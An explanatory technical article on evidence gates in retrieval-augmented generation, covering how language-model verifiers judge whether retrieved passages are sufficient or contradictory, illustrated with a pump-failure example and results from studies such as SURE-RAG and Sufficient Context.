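# Using a language model to check retrieved evidence before answering: sufficiency, contradiction and what happens next

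## Where the check sits between search and answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages found by a search, so the answer need not rely on what the model learned in training. Legal publishers sell research tools that work this way, and firms use RAG to answer questions from their own records. In the basic design, whatever the search returns goes straight to the generator, the model that writes the answer.

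An evidence gate is a step between search and answer in which a language model, the verifier, judges whether the retrieved passages contain the information needed to answer the question and whether they contradict each other. Depending on the verdict, the system lets the generator answer, searches again, fetches a newer version of a document, or declines to answer. The verifier can be the generator given a different instruction, or a separate and often much smaller model.

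### From documents to an answer

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage z into a list of numbers d(z), and another turned the question x into a list q(x). The search weighted each passage in proportion to exp(d(z)·q(x)), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The networks had already been trained so that a question and a passage containing its answer would score high together. The search kept the highest-weighted passages (five or ten during training), and the generator received them along with the question. The operator of such a system can change its source documents without retraining it, and a reader can look up where an answer came from.

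Suppose a pump manufacturer has loaded its test documents into a system like this. An engineer asks, "What share of Model K pumps failed in the 2025 field trial?" The search returns five passages.

| Passage | Content | Failure share |
|---|---|---|
| A | The pumps "performed reliably in the field" | none given |
| B | 2% failed in laboratory runs | 2%, in the laboratory |
| C | Final report on the trial: 9 of 250 failed | 3.6% |
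| D | Interim report on the trial: 4 of 200 had failed | 2% so far |
| E | Outside audit of the same trial: 15 of 250 failed | 6% |

Passage A is vague evidence: it is on the right subject but too general to determine the answer. Passage B is proxy evidence, a related fact in place of the one the engineer asked for. C and D only appear to conflict, because D dates from before the trial ended. The conflict between C and E is harder to resolve, because they cover the same trial and the same number of pumps, and nothing in either passage explains why they disagree. B and D both come to 2%, so a generator that chose the most frequent figure would answer 2% based on a laboratory result and an outdated count.

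### Why a high rank is not an answer

All five passages concern the reliability of Model K pumps, so it makes sense that a similarity search returns them all. The ranking estimates only relevance, meaning a passage's bearing on the question, whether or not it helps to answer it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Sufficient Context* that "relevant" can mean anything from containing the answer to merely sharing the question's topic.

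A semantic search returns its top passages even when the answer is nowhere in the index. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which registers a miss when a page is absent. Chen and colleagues also used SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, to test whether word overlap, the share of the question's words that appear in the passage, could show that a question was answerable. Overlap separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 where 0.5 is chance. Against unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage, the score fell to 0.573. Word overlap is a crude measure and proper relevance rankers do better, but the drop shows that overlap was measuring whether the question and passage shared a topic.

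In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool answered with *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge had decided. The researchers suspect that the search matched the name, because the plaintiff was William Luther and the word "judge" occurs nine times in the short court order.

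The generator needs sufficient evidence, meaning a set of passages that together contain enough to answer the question. Often no single passage is enough. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the question of when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his year of birth as 1969, so together they are sufficient. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second one, both passages are still on topic, but the evidence is only partial because it lacks Bong's year of birth.

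Sufficiency is close to entailment, the relation between a text and a statement that must be true if the text is. As Joren and colleagues explain, the difference is that an entailment test needs a candidate answer, while a sufficiency test only checks whether the passages would yield one. Neither guarantees that the answer is true. If someone miscounted the failures for the final report, passage C would still be sufficient, but the answer it entails would be wrong.

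### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

An answer is wrong if it does not match the facts, and unsupported if the retrieved passages do not establish it. If the search had found only A and B, a generator that answered "3.6%" from stored knowledge or by luck would be correct but unsupported. An answer copied from a miscount in C would be wrong even though a retrieved passage supports it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds that users of knowledge-intensive applications often care more about being able to verify an answer than about whether it is correct.

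Answers are correct but unsupported by the retrieved evidence, or supported but incorrect, often enough to matter. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 1,680 questions about a simulated retail business. One model graded the 16,800 answers against reference answers. Another, which did not see the reference answers, judged whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim.

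| | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42.0% | 0.9% |
| Incorrect | 24.7% | 32.4% |

The retrieved evidence supported about 43% of the wrong answers, so a check that only compared answers with evidence would have passed them. Many of the questions need a chain of lookups, and a likely explanation is that an early lookup fetched the wrong records and the later steps relied on them.

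Only 2.6% of the unsupported answers were correct, probably in large part because the data described a simulated business, which no model could have learned about in training. Models can more often answer questions about public facts from what they learned in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

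Studies differ in which of these failures they call hallucination:

- Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the word for plausible but incorrect statements, which makes it a matter of falsehood.
- *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of labelled RAG outputs, looks instead for departures from the supplied text.
- Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it cites a source that does not support it. By that standard the legal tools they tested in 2024 hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.
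- Joren and colleagues sort every response into correct, abstaining or hallucinated, so that any wrong answer falls in the last group.

So a generator that faithfully repeats a miscount from passage C hallucinates under the first definition but not the second. Vendors have added to the confusion. Magesh and colleagues found that LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations was true only in that the links led to real documents.

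Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes stating what counts as the reference truth before calling anything a hallucination. For RAG, that includes stating whether the documents override the model's memory. Until this is normal practice, hallucination rates from different studies are hard to compare, and it is safer to ask separately how many answers were wrong and how many lacked support.

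### The gate and its neighbours

A gate always takes the question and the retrieved passages. Some gates, such as the verifier of Chen and colleagues, take nothing else, while others also take a draft answer. The verifier in *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) takes a question, a candidate answer and the evidence, and returns one of three labels, which are supported, refuted or insufficient. The system gives the answer only if the label is "supported". A draft gives the verifier a definite statement to test, but writing it takes extra computation, and the verdict applies only to that draft. If the passages are A, B and C and the draft answer is "2%", the correct label is "refuted", although the evidence is enough for a different answer.

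The gate produces a verdict and an action. It can pass the evidence to the generator, retry the search (usually with a new query), refresh an outdated document and judge again, or abstain, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not allow it. The action may not match the verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) distinguishes a judge model finding the evidence insufficient from a validation rule overriding the judge's verdict, although the two look identical from outside. Fixing a gate that abstains too often would require knowing which of these had happened.

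Many systems already have a re-ranker before the point where the gate would go. It reorders the candidates from the first search, most commonly by estimated relevance, as *CAR* (2026) describes. Some newer re-rankers, such as *LURE-RAG* (2026), rank documents by utility, meaning how much each improves the generator's ability to respond correctly. But if the search returns only A and B, even an excellent re-ranker will put one of them first, whereas a gate can reject both.

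A system may also check the answer after generating it, either by comparing it with the passages or by estimating the generator's confidence. This is too late to avoid the computation of generating an answer, and it can be a poor test of the evidence. Chen and colleagues tried four methods that read a generated answer on NeoQA, a dataset of fabricated news where stored knowledge doesn't help. The methods scored between 0.503 and 0.520 at ranking sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence, barely better than chance. Checking the answer can still catch errors that checking the evidence cannot. For example, if the generator reads passage C and wrongly writes "9 of 200", the gate correctly passed the evidence, and only a check of the answer can catch the error.

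Instructing the generator to decline when the documents fall short is simpler than adding a gate, but it was unreliable in tests by Chen and colleagues. They tested 12 generators on 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. All 12 were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the figures do not carry over to the strongest current models. Within that range, greater size did not always help. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient evidence, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family answered 40.7%.

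### Where the idea came from

The three-way verdict comes from automated fact-checking. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators had labelled Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo against Wikipedia. Earlier entailment datasets supplied the passage, but FEVER also required the system to find the evidence. Annotators were told to judge each claim only by the selected sentences. For instance, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, so the guidelines asked for NotEnoughInfo. Marking the claim Refuted would be over-inference, which means treating evidence as establishing more than it does. People also found this hard. When the researchers checked 227 examples, only four had the wrong label, and most of the faulty ones had the right label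 but insufficient evidence.

Systems that had a model judge documents as part of answering followed in 2023. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a single model to mark whether each passage was relevant, and then whether it supported what the model had just written. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LLatrieval*, asked a language model, before generating an answer, whether the documents could support one, and kept updating the documents if the reply was no. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used a small evaluator to score each document's relevance separately and choose among three actions. One high-scoring document was enough for the system to trust the retrieval, so a passage like B could have passed the check by itself. Joren and colleagues then made sufficiency the explicit target.

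### Two kinds of error and what they cost

A gate can make two kinds of error. A false pass lets through evidence that is insufficient or in unresolved conflict, such as A and B alone, or C and E with nothing to reconcile them. A false block stops evidence that would have supported a correct answer, as when the gate holds back C because the interim figure in D is different. Users notice false blocks more easily because they get a refusal, whereas a false pass produces an answer that looks like any other.

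Coverage and selective accuracy measure the effect on the whole system. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. If a system receives 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 72 of those right, its coverage is 80% and its selective accuracy is 90%. A stricter gate might reduce this to 60 answers, 57 of them right, for a coverage of 60% and a selective accuracy of 95%. The stricter gate removes five wrong answers but also fifteen right ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, and a pump engineer and a casual user may well judge it differently.

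Some studies report risk instead of selective accuracy. Qiu and colleagues define risk as the share of answers given that the evidence does not support. Their measure therefore penalises a correct answer that lacks support, although selective accuracy counts it as correct.

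## How a model judges whether the evidence is enough

A gate needs a standard for "enough". Much recent work starts from the definition Joren and colleagues gave in 2024, under which a question has sufficient context if and only if some answer to it is plausible given the information in all the retrieved passages taken together. "Plausible" only means that it could be an answer at all, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place. In the pump example, passage C allows the answer "3.6%", while passages A and B allow no answer about the field trial.

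### What the definition covers

Joren and colleagues add three remarks for harder cases, one of which concerns questions that take several steps to answer. The verifier may combine facts from different passages, but it may not supply a missing link itself. For example, a context saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to determine where Bob was born, unless it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

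Retrieved context can be sufficient even when the question is ambiguous. If the question is "What sport does Mia play?" and the passages describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the context is sufficient because it distinguishes the two Mias and answers the question for each.

The last remark concerns ambiguous contexts. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient. Likewise, passages C and E together are insufficient, because they give two different failure shares and nothing in them shows which is right. This is not clear from the one-line definition alone, since either figure is a plausible answer.

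The train example relies on the fact that no train runs from Texas to France, which the context doesn't state. So the verifier may use common knowledge about the world, but it may not fill in facts about Bob. The definition has no rule for separating these two kinds of knowledge, which matters when researchers measure how accurate verifiers are.

The definition of sufficiency does not refer to the correct answer, because nobody has it when a live question arrives. An entailment test, which needs a candidate answer, is stricter. Passages that entail the candidate answer are sufficient, but sufficient passages may not entail it. For example, if two people share a name, and the reference answer describes one while the passages describe the other, the passages are sufficient but do not entail the reference answer.

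A context can count as sufficient even when the answer it contains is false, as with a miscount in passage C. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) happens to include an example. The question is which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. Rashtchian and Juan count a passage that names CERN as sufficient, but Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has called the story a myth. A verifier that only compares the question with the passages cannot detect this kind of error.

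Testing against a reference answer would not fully solve the problem either, because reference answers are sometimes wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (Hu, Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports a question about Mexican tax rules whose reference answer was an outdated amount. All four models tested gave the current amount, which was in the retrieved text, and were marked wrong.

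*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) compares sufficiency to the same concept in the law of evidence, where a single exhibit can be relevant but a court judges sufficiency on the whole record, without adding up scores for each exhibit. Verifiers differ mainly in how they reach one judgement about several passages together.

### One verdict on question and passages

The simplest verifier reads the question and all the passages and returns a single label. *The RAT* (2026), a paper on evaluating RAG, uses the barest version, in which the model replies "Yes" or "No" and gives no explanation. Joren and colleagues have the model do some work first. A prompt in their style might read:

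> Here are a question and a set of passages. List the smaller questions you need to settle to answer the main question, including its assumptions and any arithmetic. Settle each one using only the passages. Then write 1 if the passages are enough for a definite answer to the question as asked, or 0 if they are not.

Given only A and B, the model should list the numbers it needs, which are how many Model K pumps were in the 2025 field trial and how many of them failed. A has neither number and B is about the laboratory, so the label is 0. With C added, the model finds that 9 of 250 pumps failed, calculates a failure rate of 3.6%, and returns 1.

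A label of 0 doesn't show what to search for next, and a label of 1 might be right for the wrong reason, for instance because the model took B's 2% as the answer. The model's written reasoning can reveal this, but only if a person or program reads it.

Joren and colleagues tested this design in 2024 on 115 hand-labelled pairs of question and context. They deliberately made the cases hard, so insufficient contexts often mentioned the people or things in the question. They also tested an entailment model and a plain search for the answer's wording in the context, both of which need the reference answer. The error counts below follow from the published precision (the share of "sufficient" verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of sufficient cases that the verifier found).

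| Verifier | Needs reference answer | Accuracy | False passes | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one worked example in the prompt | no | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter rating model | no | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | no | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Plain answer matching | yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

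The entailment model made the fewest false passes and the most false blocks, as expected from the definitions, because entailment is the stricter test. Adding one worked example to Gemini's prompt cut its errors from 15 to 8 in 115 cases, an accuracy of 93%. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

FLAMe could process only short texts, so the researchers split each context into chunks and labelled the whole context sufficient if any one chunk was. This method cannot identify a context as sufficient when the parts of the answer are in different chunks.

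These results come from 2024 models, and accuracy was lower than 93% on other data. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) ran the same method on 11 datasets with GPT-4o, another 2024 model. Where reference answers existed, they first removed the questions that GPT-4o could answer without any passages, which made up more than half of two datasets. Accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. It was highest where the verifier had to find specific facts in Wikipedia text, and much lower on long chains of reasoning and on open-ended questions about news stories, reviews and Reddit posts.

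Some of these errors are disagreements about how strict to be. In one FaithEval example, the question is what teachers are at high risk for. The dataset's makers had deleted the sentence about burnout and labelled the passage insufficient, but the passage still listed occupational stress as a hazard of the job. A lenient verifier accepts that as enough. Jain and Garimella's own verifier scored 57.6% on FaithEval when told to accept reasonable inferences and 90.2% when told to demand explicit matches. A sufficiency verifier's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on whether its strictness matches the labellers'. An operator also has to choose how strict the verifier should be, and a pump manufacturer probably wants a strict one.

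A model may also reach different verdicts on the same evidence from one run to the next. In Jain and Garimella's example, the question is how much Metallica earned from their 2004 tour, and the passage reports that the band's earnings that year rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The model judged the passage sufficient in one run, but insufficient in another because the figure covered all the band's earnings. The second reading is fair, although the dataset labels the passage "sufficient". In their tests, the share of cases with conflicting judgements rose steeply between one run and two and levelled off after four, so a single run is an unreliable basis for a verdict.

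Newer models do not remove the problem. Chen, Hua and Xiao, whose test of word overlap came up earlier, measured how often a verifier ranks sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence for related cases, so that 0.5 is chance. Across six datasets, they report 0.784 for a frontier model asked directly and 0.540 for a local model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their own scorer, RINSE, reached 0.837 with no component larger than 1.5 billion parameters, by splitting the judgement into three. One component checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, another whether any passage offers an answer at all, and a third has a small language model read the passages together. The combined score is

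s(q, E) = Σᵣ (hᵣ − cᵣ(|E|) − μᵣ) / σᵣ

where hᵣ is the raw score from component r. The term cᵣ(|E|) removes the effect of how many passages there are, and μᵣ and σᵣ put the three components on a common scale. The correction for size is needed because larger sets of passages tend to look more complete. On IIRC, one of the six datasets, simply counting passages scored 0.891. Among IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 and the frontier model 0.774, so RINSE's advantage is not uniform.

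In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer verifiers indirectly, by checking the conclusions an agent reached with them. The agent gathers papers on a scientific claim, such as whether one protein activates another, and a judge scores the collected evidence from 0 to 1. The agent stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds. On 200 claims, its conclusion matched the label from expert databases 76% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, 73% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% with the small Qwen3.5-9B. Replacing the judge with random scores gave 70%. Gaps of a few points mean little with 200 claims, but there is no sign that Qwen3.5-9B helped. A tiny network that was trained on a different dataset and used ten summary features of the evidence reached 77%. In the one group of claims the researchers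 examined more closely, the general-purpose models scored the evidence overconfidently.

### A checklist of required facts

A verifier can instead break the question into the facts that an answer needs and look for each one. In *FAIR-RAG* (2025), a model turns the question into a list of required findings, confirms or rejects each against the evidence, and calls the evidence sufficient only if it has confirmed all of them. A prompt for this might read:

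> Before looking at the passages, list the separate facts that an answer to the question needs. For each fact, copy the shortest wording from the passages that establishes it and give the passage's letter, or write "missing". Count a fact as missing if the wording concerns a different product, place, period or measure. The evidence is sufficient only if nothing is missing.

For the engineer's question, the list and the marks could look like this:

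| Required fact | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Model K pumps in the 2025 field trial | missing | missing | found: 250 |
| Number of those pumps that failed | missing | missing | found: 9 |
| The count covers the whole trial | missing | missing | found: final report |

With A and B alone, the verdict is still 0, but the system now also has a description of what to look for. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) records each missing fact in four fixed fields: the category of the gap, the entity concerned, the attribute wanted and a short description. For a question about where the director of *Home Alone* was born, once the search has found that the director is Chris Columbus, the entity is Columbus and the attribute is his country of birth. The system can use these two fields directly in the next query.

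The judgement depends on how specific the list of required facts is. If the list had contained only "the share of Model K pumps that failed", passage B would have satisfied it without answering the question. An overly specific list can make sufficient evidence look insufficient. A report that gave the share as 3.6% without the underlying counts would answer the question, but two of the facts in the table above would count as missing.

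The facts needed to answer a question with several steps are harder to list, because some concern people or things that the question does not name. *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training search agents, uses placeholders for these. The question about the director of *Parasite* would become two facts: ⟨E1⟩ directed *Parasite*, and ⟨E1⟩ was born in ⟨E0⟩, where ⟨E0⟩ is always the answer. Each fact must take a single step, and the listed facts must link every other placeholder to ⟨E0⟩, which rules out stray requirements. A gate could write this list from the question alone, but it could not then fill in the placeholders as *KnowGPO* does, from the known answer and a successful search.

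Jain and Garimella ask a small model five times what information is missing and pick the reply most similar in meaning to the other four. A stronger model then checks whether that information is absent from the passages. If it finds the information, the verdict changes to sufficient. This check removed up to 37% of the errors left by the initial step. With its default lenient setting, the method was more accurate than a single verdict from GPT-4o on nine of the 11 datasets, all except the two that required literal matches.

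A checklist verdict can include quotations, which software can check against the retrieved passages. Hu and colleagues used AI agents to audit a set of questions on financial regulation, mostly Mexican. For 135 of the questions, the search had returned at least one passage above a similarity threshold. Agents compared the passages with the facts in the reference answer and copied out the supporting words, and a program confirmed that every quotation appeared in the text. The passages contained all the necessary facts for 98 questions, some of them for 13 and none for 22. The researchers excluded the other two questions as badly constructed. So about a quarter of the questions that had passed the similarity threshold lacked full evidence. Earlier in the system's development, a change to the search had raised the number of questions above the threshold from 25 to 44 out of 50, but the number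 with evidence that contained the answer rose by one.

String matching detects invented quotations, but it doesn't test whether a genuine quotation establishes the fact. No human expert had checked the audit's judgements about whether the quotations established the facts.

The *KnowGPO* paper compares five models' judgments with human annotations. The models went through 200 search histories and marked each required fact as established or not.

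| Verifier | Agreement with people, per fact | Output in readable form |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.947 | 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.911 | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 0.835 | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.746 | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.614 | 89.6% |

All five models received the same prompt, so the choice of model alone changed agreement by 33 points. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to how well the models combine evidence from distant steps of a search, since the weaker ones tended to look only at the latest results. GPT-4o-mini is from 2024 and the others are from 2025, so stronger models are now available. A gate also needs a rule for handling unreadable verdicts (second column), which GPT-4o-mini produced about one time in ten.

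Agreement per fact also overstates how reliable a checklist is, because errors accumulate over the list. If errors were independent, a verifier with 0.947 agreement would mark all four facts of a four-fact question correctly 80% of the time (0.947⁴), and one with 0.614 would do so 14% of the time. One question in the paper has twelve required facts, and the better verifier would mark all of them correctly only 52% of the time. A single wrong mark doesn't always change the overall verdict, since another fact may be missing anyway. But when the evidence is complete, one wrong mark causes a false block.

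A strictly worded prompt doesn't guarantee strict judging. The prompt in this comparison tells the verifier to be "PEDANTIC and ULTRA-STRICT", and its example of a mismatch is accepting evidence about Chinese labourers for a fact about the Chinese community. DeepSeek-V3.2 still made this inference, in a judgement that the researchers present to show its strengths. It marked as established that the Canadian Chinese community took part in building the Canadian Pacific Railway, on the grounds that labourers are part of the community.

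### A draft answer tested against each passage

A third kind of verifier starts from a draft answer. It compares the draft with one passage at a time, estimates the probability that the passage supports the draft, refutes it or does neither, and then combines the estimates. Small models can do this without much compute because each comparison involves little text, but combining the estimates is the hard part.

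One option is to take the highest score. Suppose the question is again when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the draft answer is 1969. The scores here are invented.

| Retrieved passages | Support scores | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Bong Joon-ho directed *Parasite*; Bong was born in 1969 | 0.30, 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *Parasite* won an award in 2019; Bong was born in 1969 | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the second row, nothing connects Bong with the film. The passage with the birth year produces the same maximum in both rows, so a gate using the maximum would pass both.

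Averaging fails in another way. Suppose the engineer's question has the draft answer "2%", and the verifier scores passages A to C as follows.

| Passage | Supports | Refutes | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "performed reliably" | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| B: 2% in the laboratory | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| C: 9 of 250 in the trial | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Passage C flatly contradicts the draft, but "neither" has the highest average score, so the verdict is "insufficient". Each extra passage that neither supports nor refutes the draft lowers the average refutation score further. The gate would still withhold the 2%, but the system might then search for evidence it already has, when it should write a new draft from C.

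Qiu and colleagues measured both effects for *SURE-RAG* (May 2026) using F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Taking the maximum scored 0.32 on supported answers and 0.79 on refuted ones, while averaging scored 0.54 and 0.73. Averaging was therefore worse at spotting refutations and better at recognising support, although neither method recognised support well.

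### How SURE-RAG combines the scores

SURE-RAG also makes separate comparisons, but it combines their results with a small trained model instead of taking the maximum or average. For each comparison, a compact language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, takes the question, one claim from the draft answer and one passage, and returns probabilities for support, refute and neutral. The system then summarises these probabilities in four blocks of features. The experiments use short answers with a single claim, but a longer answer could be split into several claims.

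| Block | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Claim coverage | whether the passages support each central claim |
| Relation strength | the highest support score, the highest refutation score and the average neutral score |
| Uncertainty | how spread out the probabilities are, and how far the passages disagree or conflict |
| Retrieval (optional) | how uncertain the search was about its results |

A logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of features turned into probabilities, uses the blocks to estimate how likely the draft is to be supported, refuted or insufficiently evidenced. The score for deciding whether to answer is

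s = P(safe) − βu

where P(safe) is the probability of "supported", u is a combined measure of uncertainty, conflict and missing coverage, and β sets how heavily u counts. The system answers only if "supported" is the most likely label and s reaches a threshold τ. The researchers chose β and τ on examples kept apart from the test. With made-up values of P(safe) = 0.80, β = 0.5 and τ = 0.60, a draft with u = 0.10 scores 0.75 and goes out. If the passages conflict and u rises to 0.60, the score falls to 0.50 and the system abstains.

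Qiu and colleagues tested it on 4,026 examples built from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from more than one passage. Some examples kept the full evidence. In others, they removed a necessary fact, swapped in passages on the same topic that lacked the required link, or left only irrelevant passages. To create refutations, they kept the evidence and changed a detail in the answer, such as a date. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

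| Verifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Maximum over passages | 0.595 |
| Word overlap only | 0.610 |
| Average over passages | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o as judge (438 of the examples) | 0.728 |
| SURE-RAG without retrieval scores | 0.837 |
| DeBERTa reading all passages together | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |

A final adjustment of the probabilities raised SURE-RAG's score to 0.908. This was a large lead over GPT-4o, but SURE-RAG had been trained on examples constructed in the same way as the test, and GPT-4o had not. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also had to return a label without writing out any reasoning.

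A DeBERTa model that reads all the passages together and predicts the label directly scored within 0.006 of SURE-RAG, a smaller gap than the variation between training runs. This suggests that most of the gain comes from judging the passages as a set, whatever the method. SURE-RAG's remaining advantage is that a person can inspect the blocks to see why it reached a verdict.

Removing the features for claim coverage or conflict changed almost nothing, and removing those for disagreement slightly improved the result. Removing the retrieval features cut the score by 0.058, the largest drop. But the retrieval scores came from the way the researchers had built the dataset and might have revealed the label. Replacing them with scores from an ordinary keyword search gave 0.835. With that replacement, SURE-RAG is still well ahead of the maximum and the average, but behind the model that reads everything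 together.

The benefit for deciding when to answer appeared only when the system answered a small share of the questions. When it answered the 30% with the highest scores, 16.4% of its answers lacked support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. When it answered 70%, the figures were 54.6% and 53.5%. These rates are high largely because supported answers made up at most about 38% of the test, so any system that answered 70% of the questions would have at least 45% of its answers unsupported.

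### Shortcuts and the HaluBench reversal

When researchers create examples of insufficient evidence by deleting or swapping passages, a verifier may learn to recognise the edits instead of judging sufficiency. Qiu and colleagues checked for this with baselines that had too little information to do the task properly. One saw only the evidence, another only the length of the text, and another only the number of shared words. They divided the best baseline's Macro-F1 by SURE-RAG's to get an "artifact ratio", where a value near or above 1 means that a shortcut explains the result. In a pilot on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, the ratio was 1.41 for word overlap and 1.21 for text length, and the researchers then used SciFact only as a cautionary example. On the HotpotQA examples the ratio was 0.68, which is better but still a concern, because counting shared words beat taking the maximum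 of a trained model's scores.

In more direct tests that held the question and answer fixed, SURE-RAG rated full evidence as more likely to support the answer than incomplete or irrelevant evidence in every comparison. The gap in probability was smallest, 0.42 on average, when the weaker evidence lacked only some of the necessary facts, and about 0.8 when it was irrelevant. GPT-4o reviewed 300 of the altered answers and confirmed that the evidence refuted 260 of them, so roughly one in eight of the "refuted" labels may be wrong.

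Other datasets have similar leaks. Chen, Hua and Xiao rebuilt a HotpotQA test by replacing one necessary passage with a distractor. A crude measure of word overlap, based on how well the worst-matching passage covered the question's important words, picked out the sufficient set with a score of 0.941. Adding the same 20 passages to both sets lowered that score to 0.510. A classifier given the passages but not the question still scored 0.743.

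Qiu and colleagues then compared SURE-RAG with GPT-4o on HaluBench, a collection of answers labelled as passing or failing a check for hallucination, and this time GPT-4o did better. It scored an F1 of 0.739 at detecting unsafe answers, compared with 0.334 for SURE-RAG. GPT-4o was right on 291 examples that SURE-RAG got wrong, and SURE-RAG was right on 113 that GPT-4o got wrong.

The researchers conclude that verifying sufficiency under controlled conditions and detecting natural hallucinations are distinct problems. They may be, but the experiment does not isolate that cause, because HaluBench also covers different subjects, has longer answers, and uses labels that do not separate refuted answers from insufficient ones. The researchers acknowledge that any of these differences could have hurt the performance of a small model trained on short HotpotQA answers.

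Another result suggests that SURE-RAG transfers poorly to new data. The best of the simple pooling methods scored 0.486 on HaluBench, well above SURE-RAG, although both used the same scores for individual passages. The trained combination of those scores, which had been so useful on HotpotQA, therefore made performance worse on HaluBench. It had probably learned to recognize the gaps left when researchers remove evidence from HotpotQA, and real searches leave different ones. A Macro-F1 of 0.895 on constructed examples is weak evidence of how the same verifier would perform on a company's own documents, where the general-purpose model with the lower score might be the better choice.

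## Vague, proxy and partial evidence: how the gate passes what it should stop

Verifiers can fairly easily reject passages that are plainly off topic. They have much more trouble with passages that are on topic but do not settle the question. *SIN-Bench* (2026) tests this with questions about scientific papers, each paired with a correct answer and a chain of evidence that is ambiguous or incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict in 41.7% of these cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 25.0% and GPT-5 in 20.8%, and the other models scored close to zero. Some of the labels are debatable because the benchmark's own checks had disagreed about the evidence in these cases, and the three named models date from 2025. Still, the low scores suggest that a strong general model can accept a correct answer without checking closely whether the evidence supports it.

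### Five kinds of near miss

| Kind | Question | What the search returns | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right subject, no specific fact | What share of Model K pumps failed in the 2025 field trial? | The pumps "performed reliably in the field" (passage A) | There is no failure count or share |
| Related measure | The same | 2% failed in laboratory runs (passage B) | The figure is not from the field trial |
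| Wrong date, place or group | The same | 4 of 200 had failed by the interim report (passage D) | The trial was still running |
| Missing link in a chain | Was the founder of Acme born in France? | Mira founded Acme; Mira was born in Alder | Nothing says where Alder is |
| False premise | Why did most Model K pumps fail in the 2025 field trial? | 9 of 250 failed (passage C) | Most of the pumps did not fail |

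Passage A is vague evidence, B and D are proxy evidence, and the two passages about Acme, an example from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, are partial evidence. A false premise is different because the question has no answer as asked, even if the passages contain every relevant fact, so another search would not help.

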